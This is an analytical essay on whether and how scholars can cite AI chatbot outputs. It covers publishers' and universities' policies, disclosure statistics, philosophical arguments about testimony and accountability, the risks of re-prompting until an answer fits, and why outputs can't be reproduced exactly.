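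The humanities are probably more permissive. MLA, whose style many literature journals use, provides a format for citing AI outputs. If a journal follows MLA and has no rule of its own, an author can reasonably assume its editors will at least consider such a citation. A literary scholar who quotes a chatbot's reading of *Mansfield Park* to argue with it would have a strong case for citing it.

Comparisons of publishers' policies mostly measure agreement about authorship and disclosure. Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* found that the policies consistently refused AI authors and that all but one, from *Science*, let authors include AI-generated content. *Science* later changed its rule, and Purdy describes the new one as allowing such content if authors cite the use appropriately. "Cite" probably means "disclose" here; *Science* refuses reference entries for ChatGPT.

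In a project published in March 2026, another team audited the AI rules of 15 major publishers, including Elsevier and the JAMA Network, then drew up a checklist for authors. The publishers agreed on principles but differed widely in practice, according to MedBound Times' *No AI Authors, No Fake Citations*.

*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (He and Bu, 2025), the largest comparison, covers 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had a policy on AI. At the rest, an author has to rely on the publisher's general rules or ask the editor. A journal's AI policy may not include a rule on citing AI outputs as sources.

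### Universities

Universities disagree more openly than journals do. Uppsala University generally tells students not to cite AI outputs unless they are discussing the output itself. University College Dublin regards generative AI as a tool, not an academic source. But Augusta University's APA guide tells students to cite AI when it was part of the writing process.

Universities differ on whether and how a student should cite ChatGPT if she asks it to shorten her introduction. At Augusta, she would add an entry to her bibliography. In Dublin, an acknowledgment would fit better, because a bibliography entry would misdescribe ChatGPT's role. In Uppsala, she would have no reason to cite the output unless her essay was about it. She could be honest about what she did at all three universities, but she would lose marks for following Augusta's practice at either of the others.

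The rules make more sense once one separates the reasons behind them, because each reason has its own remedy.

Some universities, such as TU Darmstadt, object that AI outputs are unreliable. A student can meet this objection by finding a better source for the fact and citing that. The objection is also weak when she isn't relying on the output for a fact, as when she quotes a chatbot's error to discuss it.

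Others, such as Universität Paderborn, object that readers can't retrieve the output, and a lasting copy of the chat answers that.

TU Chemnitz raises a third objection: the text has no author to answer for it. Saving or checking the chat doesn't solve this problem. A student can take responsibility for the claim herself, but then the citation only records where she got it.

Finally, a university has to assess the student's own work, which is seldom a journal's concern. Suppose an assignment asks a student to show that she can analyse a novel, and a chatbot gives her a flawless analysis of *Mansfield Park*. Even if she saves the output permanently and checks every quotation against the novel, it doesn't show that she can do the analysis herself. If she quotes and cites it properly, the marker can identify those parts of the essay and will give her no credit for them. If the instructor has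 banned AI for the assignment, citing the output shows that she broke the rule and doesn't excuse her.

Instructors at the same university differ on whether students may quote AI outputs. A computer science lecturer may want students to quote and critique them, while a lecturer who teaches essay writing may want none. A student who finds a permissive page on the university library's website should therefore still read the assignment's instructions.

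### How many authors disclose their use of AI

Editors can tell authors to disclose their use of AI, but they can rarely check whether authors do. The news report *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) covers two research letters in *JAMA* that counted authors' disclosures.

Roy Perlis, an editor at the JAMA Network, and colleagues examined more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 of its journals between August 2023 and October 2025. Authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of them, and the share rose from 1.7% at the start of the period to 6.0% at the end. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, an earlier paper by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found disclosures in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts up to May 2025.

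The BMJ Group made questions about AI use compulsory for authors in April 2024. In a letter titled *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted 1,431 disclosures among 25,114 submissions to 49 journals between April and November of that year, or 5.7%. Nearly a third of the authors who disclosed AI use didn't name the tool, which makes their disclosures of little use to readers.

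Surveys suggest that far more researchers use AI than disclose it. A summary of the published letter *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) gives survey estimates of 28% to 76%. The survey and disclosure figures are not entirely comparable, because a researcher who uses ChatGPT for grant applications will say yes in a survey and can truthfully say no about a particular manuscript. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The BMJ team suggests that some authors deliberately don't disclose their AI use and others don't know what they have to disclose. Perlis told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that editors have to trust authors to be honest.

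Authors may also worry that disclosing AI use will count against them. In the JAMA Network data, manuscripts that editors rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, were more likely to include a disclosure than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. This doesn't show that editors penalized disclosure, because authors in countries where English isn't an official language also disclosed more often, and their manuscripts may have faced other obstacles. But an author who hears only about the correlation might well decide not to disclose.

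Disclosure rates are lower still in published papers. He and Bu found disclosures in about 0.1% of the full texts they examined from 2023 onwards. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*, the share reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, and only one in 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use disclosed it. Disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals that required disclosure and those that didn't.

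Disclosure rules may work better when journals ask for a declaration in the manuscript itself. The engineering study found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. Most were in articles published by Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration, and the study concludes that the figures largely reflect where authors are asked to disclose. He and Bu worked mainly with open-access copies, so they would have missed many of the subscription articles in the engineering sample. Both findings could be right if authors ignore a sentence on a policy page but fill in a section that the journal expects in the manuscript.

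Mathematicians disclose much more, at least on the preprint server arXiv, where authors post papers before journals review them. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found disclosed AI use in 3,575 of 32,944 mathematics submissions (11%) from March to August 2026. In about half of those, AI had made a substantive contribution to the mathematics. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share also rose steeply, from 4% in April to 25% in August.

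In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked all 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September. Of these, 55.9% had no statement about AI, 34.9% reported using it for the mathematics, and the remaining 9% or so had a statement but didn't report that kind of use.

De Bie's 34.9% is far above the 6% of August preprints that, in Abrishami's analysis, credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The two figures measure different things, since an author can use AI to check a lemma without crediting it with a substantial contribution. One week in two fields is also a small sample, and AI was changing mathematics quickly that autumn. We also can't tell how many of the 55.9% used AI without disclosing it, because some presumably didn't use AI and saw no need to say so.

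None of these studies measures how often scholars cite AI outputs. The engineering study counted only statements outside the reference list, so it would have missed an article whose only sign of AI use was a reference to a chat. At the BMJ Group, 87% of the authors who disclosed had used AI to improve their writing, which gives them nothing to cite. Another 49 had used it to search the literature and 8 to manage references, but a search can produce a reference list of ordinary articles. AlFayyad and colleagues had no category for authors who used an output as a source.

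Disclosure could rise while citation falls if editors persuade authors to move ChatGPT from the bibliography to the acknowledgments. To find out, someone would have to count the chatbot entries in reference lists and ask editors how many they had removed.

### When the rules conflict

An author may face an instructor, a university, a journal and a style guide that don't agree. No single body has settled which of them wins, but this order works in most cases:

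1. Follow the binding rules of the university or publisher. An instructor or editor can usually add restrictions to these, but can't waive them unless the rules allow it.
2. Within those limits, follow the instructions for the particular assignment or journal.
3. If these don't cover the case, follow the department's guide or the outside recommendations that the journal has adopted, such as ICMJE's.
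4. Use the style guide for the format of the entry, and for the decision to cite only when nobody higher on the list has made it.

Style guides come last because their publishers don't mark essays or accept articles. APA's template for citing a chat shows an author how to write the entry if she needs one, but it doesn't oblige a medical journal's editor to print it.

A writer can often follow both of two rules that seem to conflict. If APA lets her leave out a chatbot that she used as a search engine and the JAMA Network wants it in the acknowledgments, she can disclose it there and keep it out of the references. If an instructor wants every chat in the bibliography and the style guide doesn't require that, she can add the entries.

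A thesis chapter that meets a university's rules on citing AI may need changes before a journal will accept it as an article. A doctoral student might cite 20 AI chats in a chapter, with her university's approval, and then turn the chapter into an article for a medical journal. She would have to take the chats out of the references and, if they are her data, describe them in the methods and put the full text in a supplement. If she had cited any of them for facts, she would need to find other sources or cut the claims.

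Removing a reference entry doesn't entitle her to keep the model's words. If the article still contains the model's phrase about an experiment that Fleming "had the sense not to throw away", she has to either attribute it in the text, if the editor allows that, or replace it with her own wording.

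## Whether a model can vouch for a claim

Many people who object to citing chatbots complain that nobody takes responsibility for the answer, and journals make the same complaint about AI authors. A student can save a chat so that others can find it, and she can check its claims against other works, but she can't provide a person who vouches for them. If a source has to be attributable to someone, this may be the objection she can't meet, however careful she is.

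### The argument from accountability

In philosophy, testimony is someone's statement that something is true, offered to others as a reason to believe it. A witness in court gives testimony, and so does a colleague who mentions that the library closes at six. Many citations rely on testimony. A student who cites a biography for the date of Fleming's discovery hasn't seen his notebook, so she is taking the biographer's word.

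The argument against citing a chatbot in the same way is short:

1. Testimony gives readers a reason to believe a claim only if the speaker answers for it.
2. A model cannot answer for anything.
3. Therefore a model's output is not citable testimony.

The argument is strong if answering for a claim means having something to lose, and much weaker if it only means responding to questions. Readers can ask a biographer where she found a date. If it is wrong, a reviewer can point this out, the publisher can correct the next edition, and she may find it harder to sell her next book. A chatbot will also give reasons when asked, and it will often withdraw a mistake. But it loses nothing by doing so, and the next user may get the same mistake.

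Even if a model's output isn't testimony, it could still be evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. Someone who wants to keep chats out of bibliographies altogether also has to show that they aren't evidence.

### What a speaker adds to a statement

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) argues that scholars cannot check all the evidence themselves and have to take other people's word for some of it. Its main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the analysts then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article, and a physicist who cites it is not going to repeat the work. Hardwig concluded that "most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority".

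He thought such appeals could be rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim because she has good reasons to believe that an expert does, even if she doesn't understand the expert's reasons. She may rely on a chain of people, as when her doctor recommends a cardiologist, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

A chatbot's date for Fleming's discovery probably traces back to someone who read the notebook and published the date. Other writers then copied it, and their texts helped to shape the model's parameters. But the answer contains no record of this, and a chain that began with a novelist's guess could have produced the same sentence. The biography, by contrast, has notes that the student can follow.

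Hardwig also says that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These grounds are hard to apply to a model. A user could ask what its developers rewarded during training, but she is unlikely to get an answer that helps her judge a claim about penicillin.

None of this makes accountability essential. Hardwig requires an expert to have carried out an inquiry, but his formula includes no condition about blame or responsibility. If a chatbot searches an archive, compares three records and reports the result, someone defending the citation could argue that an inquiry has taken place. Anyone who argues that accountability is essential needs a stronger account of what speakers contribute.

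Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that when a speaker tells someone something, the speaker explicitly assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what makes the statement a reason to believe. Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, gives the example of a man who gets up from the couch and heads for the fridge, obviously to get another beer. His friend then has evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If the man says that there is, his friend also has a right to complain if the fridge turns out to be empty. The friend can reason that the man wouldn't have exposed himself to that complaint without good grounds.

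According to Graham, Moran thinks that people who overhear the statement get the same reason to believe it, although only the person addressed has the right to complain. Graham compares this to speed limits. Only the police can enforce them, but every driver can count on most others not to exceed them by much.

This is useful for thinking about citations because readers of a footnote are often like people overhearing a conversation. When a sociologist cites an interview with a factory manager, her readers weren't in the room, but they can rely on the fact that the manager was answerable to her. If a chatbot gave the student no assurance, her readers have none to rely on, even if she shares the complete chat.

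Graham doesn't accept that all telling works like this, and his objections­­­­ deserve more weight than opponents of citing chatbots usually give them.

Young children tell their parents where their toys are without taking responsibility for being right, and the parents still find the toys. Moran also argues that evidence, such as a cigarette butt in an ashtray, loses its value once we learn that someone left it for us to find. Graham replies that this depends on why they left it, since they may have wanted to help us.

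In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils learn about evolution from her although she doesn't believe what she is teaching. Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's statements rather than the speaker's beliefs, so the statements have to be reliable, whatever the speaker's state of mind.

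Lackey's example of the teacher answers the common objection that a chatbot can't be a source because it doesn't believe anything, but it doesn't show that chatbots are good sources. Lackey treats testimony as something that people give, and she thinks hearers need positive reasons to trust it. The teacher's pupils have such reasons, because she works from a textbook and the school would probably notice if she departed from it. A student who relies on a chat needs comparable reasons to trust it.

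So it is too strong to say that testimony gives readers a reason to believe it *only* if the speaker is accountable for it. Accountability is one good reason to trust a statement, and without it readers need another.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

The other premise, that a model can't be held responsible for anything, has led philosophers to write a small literature on whether chatbots make assertions. To assert something is to state it as true, rather than, for example, to recite it to test a microphone.

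Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the idea that a model can vouch for a claim. Developers fine-tune chatbots (train them further after the initial training on text) partly to make their answers informative. Users treat only some outputs as statements of fact. A false date is a mistake in an answer about Fleming but not in a short story. Chatbots also do much of what we expect of people who assert things, such as defending a claim, explaining it and retracting it when it turns out to be unsupported.

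Williams and Bayne, however, say that chatbots may not understand the words they use, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what the other person thinks, or stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) treat the problem with norms as decisive. They argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. Some fine-tuned models may meet the first condition, but in their view none can be sanctioned in the relevant sense. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a sanction works when people keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their judgments. But it is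 hard to see how losing credibility could be bad for a model unless it is conscious or cares about something.

Butlin and Viebahn illustrate this with a thermometer that has a complaints button. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The criticism improves the thermometer, but nobody has punished it.

The article was accepted in April 2024, so it discusses older chatbots. That matters less than it would for a test of accuracy, because even a chatbot that always got dates right would have nothing to lose by getting one wrong.

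Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. They call her a proto-asserter because she has some of the abilities that assertion requires and has others only in part. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of abilities.

For citation, though,­ the comparison doesn't help the chatbot much.

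 A parent can reasonably conclude from "zoo!" that the family went to the zoo, but wouldn't cite the toddler for its opening hours.

More recent writers still disagree on this question. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025) argues that responsibility for a chatbot's statements seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. A broader notion would make the theory consistent, but it would help readers of a footnote only if it also gave the chatbot some reason to be careful.

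TsviBT's LessWrong forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that people who assert something stake part of their reputation on it and open themselves to further questions, and that no one does this for generated text. DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), takes a middle position, arguing that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible testifier of the standard kind.

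None of these accounts gives a reader someone to hold responsible for the date of 3 September. For citation, the premise holds in a slightly weaker form, which is that current models can't answer for a claim the way a biographer can. Anyone who wants to cite a chat as support needs another reason to trust it or another party to answer for it.

### Treating the output as an instrument reading

Scientists report temperatures without expecting the thermometer to vouch for them. Perhaps the student should treat the chatbot's answer the same way, as an instrument reading.

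The philosopher Sanford Goldberg distinguishes between beliefs that rely on another speaker's testimony and beliefs that rely on an instrument's output. Both depend on the reliability of something outside ourselves, but we can hold a speaker to standards of evidence and blame her for falling short, while we can only repair or replace a thermometer. Chatbots fit neither group neatly because they produce sentences but aren't people. Some philosophers therefore want a third category, "technology-based beliefs". That may be a good label, but we can't use it to decide whether to believe what a chatbot says.

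Readers need to know an instrument's error rate. The maker of a thermometer can compare its readings with known temperatures and then state that it is accurate to within half a degree. Scholars can test a chatbot in a similar way. If the economist who had a model fill in 300 dates of drug discoveries checks a random 60 of them by hand and finds 6 wrong, she can report an error rate of about 10%, though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

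That may be good enough for a claim about the whole table, for example that discoveries became more frequent after 1940, unless the errors are all in the same direction. It isn't good enough for the date of penicillin, because if she hasn't checked that row, she knows only that it has roughly a one in ten chance of being wrong.

The error rate also has to be measured on questions similar to the one at hand. On the same task, the models that Xu and colleagues tested did far worse with recent references than with older ones. A rate measured on famous antibiotics may be far too low for an obscure sedative, and it may no longer hold after the company updates the model.

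There is also some doubt about what a chatbot's response measures. An article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, suggests that it "tells us what a lot of people say on this topic", although hand-coding or restricted input could make this less true. If so, the response would be more useful to a historian studying popular accounts of penicillin than to a student who wants the date. Even the historian would want to know which people say it, and the chatbot can't give her a breakdown.

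Still, this is the most promising way round the argument. If someone tested one model version on the dates of 1,000 major scientific discoveries and it got 998 right, the student would have a very good reason to believe its answer about Fleming. It would arguably be better than her reason to believe a popular biography, since hardly anyone measures the error rates of biographies. But her reason would rest mostly on the test, so she would have to cite it alongside the chat. No such test exists for most questions that scholars put to chatbots.

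### Letting the company answer for it

APA style names OpenAI as the author when a writer cites ChatGPT. Corporate authors are normal, and a World Health Organization report may not name any individual writer. But people at the organization drafted the report, others approved it, and the organization will have to defend or correct it. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI had read the sentence about Fleming before the student did.

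Some philosophers have tried to treat the chatbot as a go-between. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the store for flour. He is responsible for the request even though she makes it. But a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position. When ChatGPT says when Fleming discovered penicillin, for example, it isn't passing on a claim from OpenAI.

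The idea works better when an organization adopts the outputs as its own. Williams and Bayne mention Mitchell Green and Jan Michel's case of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind all of them. By the same logic, if a health ministry ran a chatbot and officially endorsed its answers on vaccination, a scholar could reasonably cite an answer as the ministry's, and she would be citing the endorsement as much as the output.

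AI companies have generally disclaimed responsibility for their models' outputs. In its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI warned that outputs might be inaccurate, told users not to rely on them as a sole source of truth, and made users responsible for both their inputs and the outputs. One shouldn't read too much into this, because publishers of reference books disclaim liability too, though they have still chosen what to print.

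Courts may not let companies easily disclaim responsibility for what their AI systems tell users. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, against a medical practice whose website chatbot had misinformed consumers. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party. A similar argument failed in a Canadian case in 2024. Schneier and Sanders report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) that another German ruling held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued, among other defenses, that users could check for themselves. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

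These rulings weaken the claim that nobody answers for an AI output, but being liable for a statement isn't the same as vouching for it. A carmaker is liable for faulty brakes without having testified to anything. Liability does give a company a reason to prevent errors, which on Moran's account is part of what makes a speaker's assurance worth having. That reason is probably strongest where errors lead to lawsuits, such as false statements about a doctor or a business. A wrong date for penicillin harms nobody in particular, so the student can't expect liability to do much to prevent it.

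### Letting the citing author answer for it

The student could vouch for the claim herself, as journals already require of authors who use AI. This makes a person responsible for the sentence, but the citation then serves very little purpose.

If she has confirmed the date in a biography, she should cite the biography. If she hasn't, she is vouching for something she has no good grounds to believe, and adding the chat doesn't give her better ones. TsviBT makes a similar point about people who post generated text. Those who haven't investigated a surprising claim don't know that it is correct, and those who have could write something better themselves.

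She can still cite a chat to credit it for a phrase or an idea, as with the reading of *Mansfield Park*, but the citation adds no support for the claim.

Taking responsibility for a claim is also much easier than checking it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents an argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says it isn't a call to reject all use of language models in philosophical writing. A reader commenting on the post described the worry as being about papers "nodded-through" by the humans who had instigated them. An author who approves 40 generated sentences in ten minutes is responsible for all of them, and her university can punish her if they turn out to be false. But her readers also wanted her to have good reasons for believing them before she published.

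### Dictionaries, pseudonyms and encyclopedias

Scholars cite many works without knowing who wrote them, and a defender of citing chatbots might raise this as an objection. But those works usually have something else to vouch for their claims in place of a known author.

Dictionary entries rarely name their authors. A scholar who cites the *Oxford English Dictionary* for the first recorded use of a word relies on its editorial staff, and she can look up the dated quotations printed in the entry. If the editors find an earlier use, they can change the entry for everyone.

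In 1908 the journal *Biometrika* published "The Probable Error of a Mean" by "Student", the pseudonym of William Sealy Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery. Statisticians didn't need to know who he was to use the result, because the journal had accepted the paper and anyone with enough mathematics could check the argument. Readers have even less need to trust the author when a proof is machine-checked.

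Wikipedia is probably the closest comparison. No single person answers for an article, many contributors are anonymous, and instructors often tell students not to cite Wikipedia. But an article has footnotes, a public record of every edit and a page where people argue about disputed claims. If someone corrects a date, later readers see the correction unless another editor reverses it.

Perhaps the most important difference is that thousands of people read the same Wikipedia sentence, so somebody may notice an error, whereas the student may be the only person who ever reads her chatbot's answer. Links in the answer help because other people have read the linked pages, but nobody else has checked whether the answer represents those pages correctly.

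### Asking until the answer fits

Accountability also makes it harder to keep asking until someone gives a convenient answer. If a student asked ten historians whether Fleming discovered penicillin in 1927 and quoted the only one who said yes, other historians could identify him and ask him to justify his answer. With a chatbot, she could ask the same question ten times in a few minutes and delete the nine answers she didn't like.

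Suppose a claim is false, and each prompt has a 10% chance of producing an answer that supports it, independently of the others. The chance that none of ten answers supports it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so with ten prompts the student has about a 65% chance of getting at least one supporting answer. With 20 prompts, the chance rises to about 88%.

This changes how strongly a quotation supports a claim. Suppose each prompt has a 90% chance of producing support for a true claim and a 10% chance for a false one, and a reader initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. If the student asked once and quotes a supporting answer, the reader should now be 90% confident in the claim. If she was prepared to ask up to ten times and quote whichever answer supported her, she was almost certain to find one for a true claim and 65% likely to for a false one, so the reader's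 confidence should rise only to about 61%. The quotation and the saved chat could be identical in both cases.

If a scholar asked a model the same question ten times and reported that only one answer supported her claim, readers would rightly take the ten answers as evidence against it.

A scholar can quote an unrepresentative answer without being dishonest. She may feel that the first answer missed the point, reword the question, and stop when she gets an answer that sounds right. If she wants to quote one answer as typical, she should therefore settle the prompt and the number of attempts beforehand, keep every answer, and report how many agreed. Otherwise, the quote shows only that the model produced that answer at least once.

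The 65% figure depends on the answers being independent, and they often won't be, because ten answers from one model all draw on the same training. Suppose that a fifth of false claims are popular myths, which the model supports half the time, and that it never supports the other false claims. The average is still 10% per prompt. But ten prompts now produce at least one supporting answer for only about 20% of false claims, because the student is almost certain to find support for a myth and will never find it for any other false claim. But popular myths are also the false claims she is most likely to have heard and to ask about.

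Shared training also makes agreement among answers weaker evidence for a claim. TsviBT gives the example of David, who thinks badly of Alice because Carol and Bob have both accused her. He doesn't know that both are relying on Eve. Similarly, if ten answers all date Fleming's discovery to 28 September, they may all come from one popular article that got the date wrong.

Earlier attempts can also make a supporting answer more likely. If the student keeps asking within one chat, her earlier questions become part of the input, and her persistence may hint at the answer she wants. Suppose the chance of a supporting answer starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt. After ten attempts, she has a 98% chance of having found one. These rates are invented, and real ones will vary with the claim, the model and the wording. Starting a new chat for each attempt removes the hints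 but not the shared training. Even switching to another company's chatbot may help less than she expects, since both models probably learned from many of the same web pages.

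## Whether the same output can be produced again

A reader who doubts the student's quotation about penicillin can type the same question into the same chatbot. She may well get the date of 3 September 1928 again, but probably not the phrase about an experiment that Fleming "had the sense not to throw away". Reproducing an output means generating it again, which is different from retrieving a saved copy. Reproduction can fail for several reasons unrelated to the author's honesty.

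### Random sampling

Some of the variation arises because the system chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The model gives every candidate a score, and the system divides the scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities. A lower temperature makes the top candidate more likely to be chosen. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the system picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 88% of the time, and at 2 about 62%. At 0 it always picks the top candidate, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same text.

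Chat apps generally hide the temperature setting, and programmers who pay for direct access are losing control of it too. OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 rejects the setting, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). The companies don't necessarily disclose what they use instead. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) records the default sampling settings of all six services it tested as unknown.

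### Rounding errors and busy servers

Setting a model's temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee that it will produce the same text again. Computers round the numbers in a model's calculations to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1.

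Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He, argues that the variation comes mostly from the way servers batch requests. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but a server that handled exactly the same set of requests twice would produce the same results. Servers group requests from different users into batches, and the software splits up its additions differently depending on the size of the batch, which changes the rounding. If a reader reruns a prompt at a busy time of day, the model may therefore compute slightly different numbers, though the content of other users' requests doesn't affect her answer.

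Such tiny differences matter most when the model gives several words similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the differences had a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one word changes, the model continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a less accurate answer. It also found that changing the number or type of GPUs, the chips that run the model, could change the responses.

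Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common response appeared 78 times, so even an author who cited that one would have about an 8% chance of getting it again.

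He then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

This experiment used one prompt on a server that the company controlled. Varying load is plausibly also the main reason the outputs of commercial services vary, but this is an inference.

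### Repeated runs of commercial models

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4o, the same multiple-choice questions from eight tasks ten times. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices). Accuracy still differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs.

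The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst "possible" performance, which is easy to mistake for a gap between actual runs. For the best possible score, the team counted a question as correct if the model got it right in any of the ten runs, and for the worst, only if it got it right in all ten. Mixtral, the most erratic model, had best and worst possible scores of 75% and 3% in college mathematics, but no actual run came near either figure.

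The team also measured how often all ten outputs were identical, and how often all ten gave the same answer regardless of wording. On European history questions, GPT-4o produced ten identical texts 9% of the time and ten identical answers 81% of the time. On college mathematics questions, the figures were 0% and 50%. Longer outputs tended to vary more. When the team ran a small Llama model on its own machines, without the usual techniques to speed it up, the variation disappeared, which fits the explanation Thinking Machines later gave.

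Current models vary in their outputs, as these older ones did. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment*, tested seven commercial models, each through two services, such as OpenAI's own interface and Microsoft's Azure. Each of the 70 prompts contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and asked whether they met a particular requirement. The model had to return a label, a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent each prompt five times a day on two consecutive days and requested a temperature of 0 wherever the service accepted it.

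None of the 14 combinations of model and route reproduced its output exactly on every prompt, and 12 changed at least one label. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra changed its label on 6 of the 70 prompts through OpenAI's interface, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 through Anthropic's. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none, although the wording of its reasons sometimes varied.

One requirement was that a study test at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" answers cited different studies from the same document. An engineer who asked only once could have cited any of the three answers in good faith.

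Opus 5.5 changed its evidence more often than its conclusions. It cited different passages on 23 prompts and changed its label on about half as many. A scholar who reruns a prompt and gets the same conclusion therefore shouldn't assume the quotations supporting it are the same.

Suzuki's results can't separate random sampling from rounding for most of these models. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of 0, and Google's four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only the older Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at 0 without reasoning, and its full output still changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic's interface but on only 2 through Amazon's. A model name and version number therefore don't fully identify the system that produced a text, so an author should also record the interface used.

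### Updates, hidden inputs and retired models

A rerun a year later faces further obstacles, including unannounced model updates. One group of researchers could no longer reproduce its own results while revising a paper, probably because the provider had changed the model. Schulz and other members of the group describe this in *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), a collection of four short essays with replies.

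Users can rarely prove that a model has changed. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), one of Claude Opus 5's scores dropped in a second round of tests, which began about a day after the first. The drop was larger than the differences among three earlier runs, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had changed or just varied more than those runs had shown. Suzuki saw something similar with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gave the same label in all five runs on each day, so its labels would have looked stable in a one-day test, but the label changed between days on one or two prompts, depending on the route.

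Hidden inputs can differ too. The company may reword the system prompt, and some chatbots carry over details from a user's earlier chats. If the student once mentioned that she studies pharmacy, the answer about Fleming may dwell on how chemists purified the drug. A reader without that history could type the same question and get a different answer. Where the product allows it, the student can avoid part of this problem by turning off memory before she asks a question whose answer she may want to cite.

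When a chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on what it finds that day. Some chatbots search without being told to. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* lists Perplexity's Sonar as retrieving by default. If someone corrects a web page about Fleming between two runs, the second answer may differ from the first because it is more accurate.

The company that runs a model may retire it, after which nobody outside the company can rerun a prompt on it. A doctoral student who quotes a model in her first chapter may find it gone before she submits her thesis.

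### Why a long passage rarely comes back word for word

Even a very consistent model will rarely repeat a long answer exactly. If each token in a 200-token answer has an independent 99% chance of matching the original, the chance that all of them match is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%. The chance is about 82% for a 20-token sentence and about one in 23,000 for a 1,000-token essay.

The calculation works even though words in a text depend on each other, because it only requires each token to have a 99% chance of matching when everything before it has matched.

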